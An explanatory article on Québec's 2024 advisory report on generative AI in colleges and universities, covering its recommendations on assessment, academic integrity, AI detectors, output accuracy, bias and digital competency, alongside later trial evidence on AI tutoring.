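# Québec's 2024 report on generative AI in colleges and universities

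## Who wrote the report and how it was made

*Intelligence artificielle générative en enseignement supérieur* (2024) is a 113-page report on the use of generative AI in Québec's colleges and universities. Two public advisory bodies wrote it together: the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation (CSE), which at the time advised the government on education, and the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (CEST), which advises it on the ethics of science and technology. They call for a cautious, unhurried approach and make 20 recommendations, meant to apply if use of the technology becomes normal.

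Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. The two bodies' main example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to compose its answers.

The CSE and the CEST are cautious because of "the absence of tangible evidence of the large-scale effectiveness" of generative AI in higher education, as they write in their official English summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. In the meantime, they offer teachers constructive alignment as a test, the principle that a course's activities and assessments should serve its stated objectives. Their other recommendations cover academic integrity (honesty in study, teaching and research), digital competency (the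 ability to use digital tools confidently, critically and creatively), the accuracy of the models' output, and ethical matters including privacy, copyright and energy use.

The "if" attached to the 20 recommendations is a little odd, since the CSE and the CEST write in their conclusion that generative AI is in higher education to stay. They probably did not want anyone to read the recommendations as encouragement.

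### The two bodies

Québec founded the CSE in 1964, along with the education ministry. The CSE could answer requests from ministers or publish opinions on its own initiative, and it covered education from kindergarten to university. The CEST has existed since 2011 under the minister responsible for the economy and innovation, and the government appoints its thirteen members. The two bodies initiated the report themselves, without a request from a minister.

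The recommendations of the CSE and the CEST are not binding, so ministers and universities may follow all, part or none of them. The two bodies warn that signatories of the many ethical charters for AI, which also lack legal force, can give a false impression of compliance, and that few of these charters include examples of how to apply them. The report does specify whom each of its own recommendations is addressed to.

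The Conseil supérieur de l'éducation (CSE) became the Conseil de l'enseignement supérieur on 1 April 2026, according to a notice on its page for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. The change comes from Bill 23, the *Loi modifiant principalement la Loi sur l'instruction publique*, which became law on 7 December 2023 and appeared in the Gazette officielle du Québec in February 2024. The law also restricts the council's advice to higher education and revises its membership. The government had introduced the bill on 4 May 2023, twelve days before the CSE and the CEST announced their joint project, so the council did all of its work on the report while the government was planning to narrow its mandate.

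A teachers' federation within the CSN, a union confederation, called the narrower mandate senseless and predicted that it would encourage people to look at each level of schooling in isolation. The objection is somewhat relevant to the report, which recommends a single framework of digital competency from preschool to university. The renamed council can now advise on only the last part of that range.

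The Conseil de l'enseignement supérieur has kept the *Code d'éthique et de déontologie* (2023), which the CSE adopted in March 2023 and the new council amended in July 2026. AI was still an issue before the council in April 2026, when the FQPPU, the federation of Québec's university professors, sent it a brief titled *Rapport sur l'état et les besoins de l'enseignement supérieur* (2026). The brief lists AI among three main issues and describes it as a transformation without collegial governance. In October 2026 the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM, 2026) congratulated Elsie Lefebvre on becoming the new minister of higher education.

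### From a conference to a report

Media coverage of ChatGPT in Québec, as elsewhere, was mostly about plagiarism and cheating, but reactions within colleges and universities ranged from enthusiasm to fear. By spring 2023 some institutions had fully or partly banned it, and a student association knew of at least one college that blocked it on its Wi-Fi. On 15 May 2023 the minister of higher education held a one-day conference on the subject. More than 1,000 people took part, according to CNW's *Québec annonce la composition officielle de l'Instance de concertation nationale*, a later government press release.

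The next morning the CSE and the CEST announced a joint committee of experts in *Intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur* (2023), a release from the Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie. In it, Jocelyn Maclure, then president of the CEST, said that the benefits of generative AI looked uncertain and the risks of harm serious. The report took a similar position a year later, so its caution predated the consultation, though the consultation may have confirmed it.

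The committee had ten members. Besides Maclure and Monique Brodeur, the CSE's president, they were:

- Luc Bégin, a philosopher at Université Laval, who took over from Maclure as president of the CEST in February 2024
- Daniel Weinstock, who taught law and philosophy at McGill
- Richard Khoury, from Laval's faculty of science and engineering
- Janie Brisson, a professor of education at UQAM
- Yves Munn, who ran digital teaching projects at UQAM
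- Jérémie Bisaillon, a student researcher at UQAM
- Miriam Fahmy, a CEST member who worked for an organization in the social economy
- Edith Gruslin, a biology teacher at the Cégep d'Ahuntsic

A cégep is a public college that students attend between secondary school and university, or for technical training. Going by the posts listed, Gruslin was the only college teacher on the committee. Staff of the CSE and the CEST drafted the text, and two outside academics reviewed it. The two bodies also thank several experts, among them Joëlle Pineau, who was a professor at McGill and vice-president for AI research at Meta.

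Also on 16 May, the two bodies emailed a questionnaire to the heads of universities, cégeps and accredited private colleges, and to organizations with a stake in higher education. Its three parts covered what the organization was already doing about generative AI, its concerns, and its suggestions to the government. Each answer could be up to two pages long. Respondents had until 23 June, a little over five weeks at the end of the academic year.

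The CSE and the CEST received 26 briefs. Ten came from colleges (eight cégeps, the private college Mérici, and the First Nations college Kiuna) and seven from universities or university networks. The other nine came from two associations of colleges, an association for college teaching, four unions or staff federations, and two student unions. No English-language cégep filed a brief. Neither did the Université de Montréal, although the CSE and the CEST quote its new disciplinary rule on AI as an example.

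The brief from the Université de Sherbrooke (2023) is an example of the answers. The university's teaching-support service wrote it, and it arrived on 16 August, almost eight weeks late. Under the first heading, the service reported a working group of about ten educational advisers, an official statement on AI, and an introductory workshop on ChatGPT that had reached 234 people in nine sessions between April and June. For the second, it used a short survey of 85 advisers, librarians and others who support teachers. About a third of their comments were about assessment. Some wondered whether to return to handwritten exams in a supervised room. Others considered interviewing students individually about their assignments, but class sizes made this unrealistic. One instructor had told a workshop that it was not human to be asked to fight AI.

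For the third part, the service polled its own working group. The group advised letting students use AI, avoiding heavy spending on plagiarism-detection platforms (which, it argued, don't change how teachers assess), funding experiments and research, and legislating on confidentiality and AI's place in programmes. Much of this resembles the final recommendations, particularly the funding for research and training. But these are the views of the people who train teachers at Sherbrooke. The views of its professors and students appear only secondhand, and a survey of all students was planned for that autumn.

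The CSE and the CEST describe their method in an annex. Staff divided the briefs into passages, sorted them by theme and level of education using the text-analysis software NVivo, and recorded their contents without interpreting the motives behind them. The committee then applied two frameworks. The first was an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, a common business planning method that Québec's ministries must also use for their strategic plans. Here, strengths and weaknesses are things an organization controls, while opportunities and threats come from outside. One contributor classed generative AI as a threat to academic integrity, another classed it as an opportunity to rethink assessment, and several named the lack of government guidelines as a weakness. The second framework was a list of values, including fairness, academic freedom, professional autonomy and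 the duty to avoid harm, which the committee weighed against each other where they conflicted.

Collecting briefs is a reasonable way to find out what worries institutions, but it cannot establish whether generative AI helps or harms learning. For that, the committee had to rely on research that was barely a year old. The two bodies concede that the briefs do not represent the full range of opinion and that interest groups wrote most of them. They still judge the number sufficient, because on most topics further briefs had stopped adding anything new. They chose whom to ask and held no debate with the contributors afterwards. They also promised not to link any quotation to an organization, so although readers can often tell that a passage comes from a college or a union, they cannot tell which one, or whether three quotations on a page come from the same brief.

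The committee's mandate covered the training and assessment of students and the professional development of teachers, and did not mention research. The committee made its one substantial point about research in the conclusion, where it said that graduate students earn money and learn their trade by marking assignments and compiling research data, and that universities might save on wages by giving that work to AI. It asked for further study.

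The letter to contributors had promised a report in December 2023. The CSE and the CEST presented it on 24 April 2024.

### What the ministry can make institutions do

Ten of the 20 recommendations go to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur (MES), the ministry responsible for colleges and universities. It shares one of these with the institutions and another with the education ministry. Three more go to the government as a whole, and the other seven go to institutions, teachers, support staff and researchers. Whether the recommendations are carried out therefore depends heavily on what the MES can do, and the CSE and the CEST admit that the ministry's power is limited.

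The ministry's power is weakest over universities. Relations between the state and the universities have rested on autonomy since a royal commission on education reported in the 1960s. One statute lists the universities, lets them award degrees and sets out their obligations. Another, from 2022, protects academic freedom. The government fixes tuition fees by decree. Beyond that, the ministry influences universities mainly through its funding rules, which can steer the direction of teaching, the creation of programmes, building projects and some partnerships. One recommendation suggests that every course outline state which uses of AI the teacher allows. The ministry could ask universities to do this and fund the work, but on the two bodies' account of the law it has no obvious way to write the rule itself.

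The ministry can do more with cégeps. The state funds them, negotiates most of the terms of their collective agreements, regulates admission, assessment and certification, and awards the diplomas. The ministry also draws up the programmes of study, while each college chooses the learning activities that teach the required competencies. Every cégep must publish a strategic plan that takes the ministry's own plan into account, then report each year on its results. If the ministry's plan addressed AI, all the cégeps would therefore have to consider it in theirs, at least formally. The CSE and the CEST suggest that the ministry and the institutions all include generative AI in their plans, to reconcile central leadership with institutional autonomy.

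A college representative wanted a clear vision from the ministry to guide everyone's decisions, but a professional association on the university side reminded the committee that universities govern themselves without undue interference from the state. The two bodies that issued the report say they tried to balance these demands, which may explain why so many of the recommendations ask the ministry to "support", "offer" or "reaffirm" something and so few ask it to require anything. Support still costs money, and the government's previous digital plan for education, which ran from 2018 to 2023, was a C$1.186 billion investment.

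### How many students were using it

The report has little data on how much generative AI is used, even though the technology is widespread. The CSE and the CEST rely mainly on a spring 2023 survey by a university partnership on plagiarism prevention led by Martine Peters. In that survey, 22% of students said they used tools like ChatGPT in their learning activities. A footnote adds that, in the same study, 13% of 896 students at seven Québec universities had used ChatGPT in their assignments.

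The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem counts in the first group, but counts in the second only if they use ChatGPT for work they hand in. Some students in the first group may also have used other tools. For a teacher worried about assessment, 13% is the more relevant figure, though it relies on students admitting to something their university may have forbidden.

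Both figures were soon out of date. ChatGPT had been public for about four months at the time of the survey, and the CSE and the CEST assumed that use had grown since. They cite one other poll, in which the consulting firm KPMG questioned 5,140 Canadians in May 2023. Students made up 11% of the respondents who used generative AI, which does not show what share of students used it. The CSE and the CEST give no percentage for teachers, only examples from the briefs and the literature, such as drafting course outlines, exercises and quizzes. Their first recommendation is therefore that the government fund research into who uses generative AI in higher education, how much, and why.

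## Generative AI in courses and assessments

The CSE and the CEST gave teachers a test to apply to each use of generative AI, based on constructive alignment, rather than a list of permitted and forbidden uses. The CSE had offered much the same advice about digital tools in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

A teacher starts with the learning objective, meaning what students should know or be able to do by the end of the course. The teacher then asks what problem a generative AI tool would solve, since there is little reason to use one if there is no problem to solve. Next, the teacher checks whether the tool would do the mental work that students are supposed to be learning to do. Under Recommendation 3, teachers and institutions should avoid such uses. The teacher decides whether to use the tool after these steps, and may conclude that another tool or a person would do the job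 better.

According to one college's brief, its computing department lets students use generative AI in assignments, including for programming problems, while its philosophy department has moved take-home essays into the classroom to keep the technology out. For philosophy, the test gives a fairly clear result, because the objective is to build an argument and a chatbot that writes the essay also builds the argument. In computing, the result depends on the course. Students who can already program may learn to tackle larger problems by leaving routine code to AI, and they will probably work that way after graduating. In a first course, writing routine code is the objective, so allowing AI to do it would fail the test. A philosophy student could also have a chatbot tidy the syntax of a finished essay and lose very little, unless the course also marks the writing.

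### Cognitive offloading

Handing mental work to a tool, or cognitive offloading, is older than generative AI. The CSE and the CEST cite research suggesting that people with internet access tend to remember how to find information rather than the information itself. They worry about chatbots because summarizing a text, drafting an essay or criticizing a claim can be how a student learns a discipline, even when the work is tedious. A union told them it was already seeing students lose the habit of effort. It argued that people form their thoughts by writing, and that study skills and independence weaken without practice.

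Other experts whom the CSE and the CEST cite think offloading can help because it frees attention for harder tasks. For example, a student who uses a spreadsheet for arithmetic can focus more on interpreting the results. According to one brief, students could practise as often as they liked with feedback from an AI tool, without waiting for a teacher to mark each attempt. Several contributors compared chatbots to the calculator, which became a normal part of mathematics teaching, while others thought the comparison complacent.

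The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Offloading a task does harm when the task is what the student was supposed to learn, or when the student does nothing with the attention it frees. A teacher can usually judge the first from the course objectives, but the second depends on how students behave, which can't be judged from the objectives.

### Why the decision stays with teachers

In Recommendation 5, the CSE and the CEST ask the ministry to reaffirm that teachers decide whether and how to use generative AI in their teaching. They cite academic freedom and professional autonomy. They also argue that teachers have specialized knowledge of their subject and of teaching, whereas most AI tools are general products that may serve commercial interests before educational ones. Unions feared that institutions would use AI to save money or cover staff shortages, which would break up teachers'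 work and make their jobs less secure.

The scheme's weakness is that teachers can't apply the test well without knowing how a given use of AI affects learning. This is the test's most important step, and until studies provide the evidence, teachers may have to guess at it. The lack of evidence is also why the CSE and the CEST are cautious. They warn that an untested use could be harmful or useless. Recommendation 1 therefore covers studies of learning and cognition, pilot projects in colleges and universities, and research on who uses AI.

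### What trials have found since

The University of Maryland ran the kind of trial the CSE and the CEST had in mind. The university asked researchers to study its own AI tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students, and in fall 2025 they randomly assigned it to 15 of 30 instructors, as Barshay (2026) recounts in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower where students had access to the tutor. A standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread, and a drop of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD.

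Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Liu and colleagues estimate that students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as other students. They classified about 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, 11% as involving practice or test preparation, and under 1% as seeking feedback on the student's own work.

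Only about 15% of the students who had access to the tutor ever used it, so these results are weaker evidence against AI tutors than they seem. If the other 85% were unaffected, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 SD to produce the average, which is hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, makes a similar objection in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* and adds that only two instructors ended the term with the software in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The rest left it on the default, which gives them the answer. With 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also shift the grades. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. The wider launch is on hold.

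Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found gains in a larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, which followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own class, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got theirs immediately and which got theirs a term later. Many instructors built coaches that asked questions before giving answers, and some had students interview simulated clients or managers. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD when analysed by student and by 0.26 SD when analysed by class, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.51 SD for the class-level effect.

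Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting teachers design the tools, which would support recommendation 5. Their trial doesn't really test this, because no class received a standard tool chosen by someone else. It shows that the teacher-designed tools worked better than having no such tool, among teachers who had agreed to take part and who received training and technical help. The trial was also too small to show which designs worked. Maryland's instructors had some control too, since they selected the course materials and could change the mode.

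Two shorter experiments tested chatbots with students studying alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use ChatGPT. On a test without AI, the students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher than the others immediately afterward and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gain lasted among students who used ChatGPT as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This distinction would be useful to teachers, but the evidence for it is limited because the students chose how to use ChatGPT and the second group was very small, probably fewer than ten people.

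In the other experiment, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first. This is some evidence against the assumption that students must always work unaided before getting help.

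Better homework and students' own impressions are both poor guides to learning. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students with early access to an AI tutor for mathematical proofs got higher homework marks, but the benefit did not carry over to exams. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, one instructor compared a section that could use AI with one that could not. Students in the section with AI were more confident and engaged but did no better on supervised exams.

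The CSE and the CEST also endorsed the view that automating a growing share of teachers' tasks was out of reach for the foreseeable future. This was too confident, at least for tutoring. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Test preparation, though a service people pay for, is only a small part of teaching a course.

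A teacher applying the test in 2026 therefore has more information. AI can help students learn, and the evidence tends to favour uses in which students still do the thinking. A teacher can find out whether AI is helping students learn in a particular course by examining them without it.

### Rules on academic integrity

When students hand in AI-generated work as their own, the teacher can't tell what they have learned, and honest classmates may be at a disadvantage. The CSE and the CEST think that institutions have put too much responsibility for preventing this on students. In their view, institutions should provide everyone with workable rules and resources, teachers should give students clear instructions, and students should do their work honestly.

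Recommendation 6 is that the ministry have a province-wide body write guidelines on responsibilities when generative AI is used in courses and assessments. Course outlines would list the permitted uses of AI and whether students must report them. Students would remain responsible for the accuracy of what they hand in, including any false information the model generates. Copying out AI-generated content in full without acknowledging the source would be a breach unless the teacher says otherwise.

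That last rule is easy to understand but covers only the simplest case. A student who pastes in a whole answer from ChatGPT has broken it, but one who rewrites that answer sentence by sentence may not have, even though the ideas and their order still come from ChatGPT. A student who works out an argument in Spanish and has ChatGPT translate it has done far more of the thinking, yet may hand in a text that is entirely AI output. The CSE and the CEST ask whether students should have to report every sentence that a chatbot corrects, shortens or translates, and whether such help in individual work is closer to using a spellchecker or to getting forbidden help. One organization asked how many transformations a text can go through and still be the student's own.

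They leave the answer to each teacher, which is consistent with the test, since a translation course and a history course have different objectives. But students must then learn a new set of rules for every course. Université Laval had already suggested a stricter default, under which teachers treat any use they have not approved in advance as unauthorized help. Under that default, unapproved paraphrasing and translation with AI are clearly unauthorized, but fairly innocent corrections become doubtful too.

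The CSE and the CEST say that teachers may also lack integrity if they have AI produce entire case studies or course notes without saying so, or if they have it mark assignments and don't check the results. In Recommendation 10, the two bodies ask teachers to keep exercising their professional judgment when they delegate tasks, especially marking, where a mistake can harm a student.

### The trouble with detectors

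Several companies sell software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The CSE and the CEST advise against relying on it. They point out that the programs flag some human writing as AI and miss some AI writing, usually give a probability without reasons, and may require a teacher to upload students' work to a company without the students' consent.

AI detectors can lead to many false accusations. Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 essays correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the accused students will be innocent. It will also miss ten AI-written essays. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the same detector would flag 18 correctly and 49 wrongly. A teacher who sees one flagged essay doesn't know how many of the college's essays AI wrote, and so can't tell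 how likely the flag is to be wrong.

An AI detector's score does not help much. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a discussion of the mathematics of detection, gives the example of an essay that a detector labels 98% AI-generated. The number could be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. The paper also describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Using ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays made them look more human to the detectors, and the rate dropped to 11.6%.

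Those detectors date from 2023, and some current ones are much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Very few were labelled as AI, though the count was higher when it included essays labelled "mixed". Turnitin, a widely used detection company, reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). At exactly 1%, 9 of the 99 accusations in the example would be false. If each honest essay carried an independent 1% risk, a student who wrote 40 of them over a degree would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag.

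How often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated depends heavily on which detector a college buys. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested a range of methods on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022. The share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the method.

Even an accurate detector could not enforce the rule on full transcription. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) explains that commercial products often give high scores both to a student's own work polished by AI and to a draft written entirely by AI. Yet a teacher may allow the first and forbid the second. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) is more favourable to detectors and argues for training and agreed institutional rules instead of a ban. The CSE and the CEST's objection to using a score as proof still holds, but a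 flag from one of the better products might be a reason to talk to a student about the essay, if the college has decided beforehand what happens next.

### Trust between teachers and students

False accusations are also bad for teaching. The CSE and the CEST cite research, not all of it from higher education, linking caring relationships between teachers and students to better learning and motivation. Students told them they feared intrusive monitoring, such as software on their own phones or programs that record keystrokes during exams. Some teachers disliked the climate of suspicion and did not want to become investigators. One university advised against a disciplinary approach altogether. It wanted teachers to get to know their students' strengths and weaknesses, and to design assessments on the assumption that AI exists.

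In recommendation 8, the CSE and the CEST ask institutions to encourage openness about AI in assessment, but say little about how. Clear course outlines would probably encourage this openness more than any awareness campaign, since students are unlikely to discuss their use of AI if they're unsure whether it counts as cheating. Teachers' use of AI can also damage trust, and a teacher who leaves the marking to AI may miss what the class has failed to understand.

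### Changing the assessments

If teachers can't reliably detect AI use, they can change what they ask students to do. The CSE and the CEST review several options, of which the supervised exam is the easiest to defend. Li and colleagues relied on supervised exams in their trial. They dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the analysis of learning because the assessments had no verifiable safeguard against AI use, and they did not count honour codes as one.

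Colleges and unions raised practical objections to supervised classroom assessment. A cégep pointed out that some competencies are hard to assess in a classroom, by their nature or because of the time and resources involved. A union said that supervised assessment takes hours away from teaching and that rooms are scarce at peak periods. A growing number of students are also entitled to use a computer, so the college must watch them or lend them locked-down machines.

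The evidence for oral work is stronger than it was in 2024. *What's Old Is New* (Duchi, Hartog and Sun, 2026) reports an experiment in a Stanford probability course that randomly assigned students to graded homework or weekly tutorials of four students. In the tutorials, each student solved a variant of a homework problem at the board, without notes and without knowing in advance which problem it would be. The tutor graded preparation and engagement from 0 to 2, not whether the answer was right. Among the 66 students analysed, those in tutorials scored 14.9 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11.4 points higher on the final. Some of the difference may come from extra time with an instructor, because the homework students could skip their weekly problem sessions.

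Duchi and colleagues estimate that the tutorial format needs fewer than four students per weekly hour of teaching assistants' work. Their own university has 1.5 to 2, and the large public universities they looked at have about 3 to 4. A cégep teacher with no assistants and a class of 40 would have to hold ten 50-minute tutorials a week, more than eight hours for a single course. Sherbrooke's staff had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about interviewing students one by one.

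Grading the process takes fewer resources. One college proposed collecting traces of how students produced an assignment as well as the final version, and researchers cited by the CSE and the CEST suggest asking for prompts or entire chatbot transcripts. Portfolios and reflective reports also document the process. But a chatbot can now write the outline, the early drafts and the reflections on what the student found difficult. Evidence of the process is more reliable if the teacher has watched some of the work, as in the Stanford tutorials.

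The advice on complex and realistic tasks has aged worst. The CSE and the CEST passed on researchers' suggestions that students apply their knowledge to complicated invented cases or solve real-life problems, because ChatGPT might not answer suitably. Assigning web pages, videos and animations was also supposed to help. Current models can analyse a detailed case and build a web page. Another tip was to try exam questions on ChatGPT and drop those it answered well, which the CSE and the CEST already considered laborious. Today, this would leave teachers of most undergraduate subjects with very few questions. Realistic tasks are still worth setting if they resemble the work that graduates will do, but they don't show who completed them.

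Contributors considered tests of declarative knowledge, the facts and theories of a subject, the most exposed to cheating, and wanted assessment to move towards analysis and creation. The CSE and the CEST were more cautious. Citing a good deal of cognitive science, they replied that critical thinking depends heavily on what a person already knows about a subject. They also warned that harder exams, without changes in teaching, would hurt students who already struggle to pass. Recommendation 10 therefore asks teachers to revise their assessments where necessary but to keep testing declarative knowledge. This advice is still sound, because AI can now do difficult assignments too. A supervised test of basic knowledge is at least as secure as an ambitious take-home project, and much cheaper to run than tutorials.

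Nearly all of these changes take up teachers' time. Under Recommendation 7, institutions would spread the work by sharing guides and examples. The recommendation also includes a check on whether uneven use of AI distorts grades and R scores, which weigh heavily in university admission. Under Recommendation 9, the ministry would give teachers and support staff time, training and resources to redesign their assessments. A union had asked whether there would be money to release staff for this work, but the recommendation includes no amount.

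## Accuracy, equity and student data

The CSE and the CEST warn that ChatGPT and similar tools often produce false or approximate statements because language models predict likely words rather than identify correct answers. The likely words are usually true when thousands of texts cover a subject in much the same way, but on an obscure subject or a question with no settled answer, the model can write an equally fluent sentence that is false.

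The two bodies call this fabrication rather than hallucination, the more common word, because software doesn't perceive anything. In one of their examples, a journalist at *La Presse* asked ChatGPT for a list of journalists who had faced allegations of sexual misconduct. The list included three people with no public connection to any such scandal.

Readers often miss these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. A chatbot's polite, human-like manner makes this worse, as does good prose, which people tend to take as a sign of accuracy. The CSE and the CEST also cite habit, low self-confidence and lack of time, for instance at the end of term or when a student has a job.

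One student association argued that unreliable answers sharpen critical thinking, which may be true of students who know enough to notice a mistake. But a cégep pointed out that judging an answer takes expertise in the subject, which beginners don't have. Under Recommendation 17, institutions, teachers and support teams that use generative AI would explain the risk of unreliable answers and encourage students to consult other sources, especially primary sources and their teachers. Encouraging students to consult other sources is more useful than explaining the risk, because students can't tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong.

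### Chatbots that cite their sources

When the CSE and the CEST wrote their report, ChatGPT generally gave no precise sources. Bing Chat did, but its information was often wrong. Chatbots now commonly search the web and link to pages, which should make Recommendation 17 easier to follow.

Every morning in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at UQAM, asked seven chatbots in French for Québec's five main news stories. He reports in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* that only 37% of the 839 responses included a complete, genuine link. The summary was accurate in 47% of cases and partly accurate in just over 45%. Gemini attributed a report of a bus drivers' strike to a news outlet it had invented, with a web address that meant "fictional example".

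A student who clicked on that link would have seen the problem at once. The chatbots also made errors when they cited real sources. Grok claimed that asylum seekers had been mistreated in Chibougamau and cited a *La Presse* article, but the article described a successful trip on which 19 of 22 people received job offers. Roy also found 111 stories in which a chatbot had added a conclusion that the article didn't support, such as that an accident had "reignited the debate" on road safety. A student has to read the source, as well as check that it exists, to catch these errors.

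A larger study that autumn had similar results. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including CBC/Radio-Canada, assessed four assistants' answers to news questions. The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of responses, most often with the sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, according to Heise's *European Broadcasting Union*, so students can't count on a chatbot to decline a question it can't answer reliably.

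News is a hard test, though, because the events are recent and many outlets block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. Chatbots are much less likely to get a question about photosynthesis wrong, and better models have since replaced those of 2025. Still, chatbots continue to make errors on current, practical questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on seven chatbots, whose answers about how to vote in the US were outdated or inaccurate 13.9% of the time in October 2026. ChatGPT erred about one time in ten and Claude one time in three, although OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A general warning about "AI" leaves out these large differences between chatbots.

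### Bias and First Peoples' knowledge

An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Models learn mostly from the internet, where Western, industrialized and English-speaking cultures are overrepresented. *Guide pratique pour un usage équitable et inclusif de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Boivin, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault, 2026), written for Québec colleges and universities, describes a hypothetical student who asks a model for the main approaches to economic growth and the environment. The answer covers carbon pricing and new technology but leaves out degrowth and feminist economics. The student can't easily notice the omission, and checking the answer's links wouldn't reveal it.

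Contributors to the 2023 consultation wrote that the data AI uses to answer questions about First Peoples are limited and come mainly from colonial archives, so the answers are likely to contain colonial and racist biases. They feared this could set back the revival of Indigenous languages and cultures. One organization cited the Māori of New Zealand, who have for years demanded sovereignty over their data and knowledge, particularly about their language. The Māori worry that companies will profit from this knowledge, then control access to it and sell it back to Indigenous institutions. The CSE and the CEST report that, for First Nations and Inuit, traditional protocols should govern access to their knowledge, but algorithms take no account of these protocols.

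These two concerns are hard to satisfy together. A company might reduce the bias by training its model on more material from First Peoples, but communities want to control that material. They may prefer poorer answers from ChatGPT to losing that control. None of the 20 recommendations mentions First Peoples. Under Recommendation 17, a teacher would at least explain the bias to students, but this would not settle who holds the data.

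### Unequal access and the R score

The CSE and the CEST worry that generative AI could widen the gaps between students. Some have better computers, faster internet or more practice than others. In a 2020 study of Quebecers aged 14 to 29, young people with more educated parents owned more digital equipment. Many young people who use technology easily for entertainment struggle to learn with it. Students who write good prompts in English also very probably get better information, which is a drawback in a mostly French-speaking system. If students with these advantages gain more from AI, their grades and R scores may rise.

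The R score makes this worse because it partly compares students with their classmates. If a class averages 75% and AI adds six points to the marks of half the students, the average rises to 78%. A student who got 75% without using AI goes from average to below average for the same work.

Boivin and colleagues add that paid models are generally better than free ones, so a well-funded university that buys a licence gives its students an advantage. They want common solutions for the whole network so that all students have tools of comparable quality. This would help with access but might not equalize results. In the Maryland trial, all the students with access had the same tutor, yet those whose parents had not been to university seemed to lose the most.

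AI may also narrow the gaps. Contributors hoped that AI tutors would be available at any hour, leaving teachers more time for students who are disabled or struggling. An Italian study from before ChatGPT found that, with equal access, good digital skills significantly improved disadvantaged students' school results.

Boivin and colleagues are warier about AI's effects on students with disabilities. Speech recognition makes more mistakes for some users, and an assistant that sends constant reminders could distract a student with ADHD. Colleges might also use such tools to justify cutting human support. Replacing an essay with an oral presentation to keep AI out can penalize anxious students. These are plausible examples, not measured effects, and the guide deliberately leaves out the benefits.

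The CSE and the CEST didn't know whether generative AI would increase or reduce inequities overall, so in Recommendation 16 they ask the government to support research on that question and on what institutions could do about inequities. There still seem to be no published measurements of generative AI's effect on grades or R scores in Québec.

### The digital competency framework

The CSE and the CEST mainly propose training to address both misplaced trust and unequal skills. Québec already had a basis for this training in the *Cadre de référence de la compétence numérique*, a framework the education ministry published in 2019. It describes a single digital competency with 12 dimensions. Ethical citizenship is at the centre, and the others include technological skills, information literacy, critical thinking, collaboration and problem solving. Its designers kept it general so that new technology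 wouldn't make it obsolete, and the two bodies think it remains relevant to generative AI.

The digital competency framework is not binding, the law doesn't protect digital competency, and college programmes don't explicitly include it. Teaching it therefore depends on each institution's budget and priorities, and according to the CSE and the CEST, no one in particular is responsible for it. In 2020, the CSE warned that the framework would produce uneven results without formal requirements, assessment and resources.

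Under Recommendation 12, the two education ministries would update the framework as a continuum from preschool to higher education, and the higher education ministry would affirm in its policies and regulations that digital competency and AI literacy are essential. The recommendation is weaker than the CSE's own 2020 diagnosis because it doesn't call for anyone to assess digital competency. The ministries would also have little information to work with, since the last large surveys of students' digital skills dated from 2012 for colleges and 2011 for universities.

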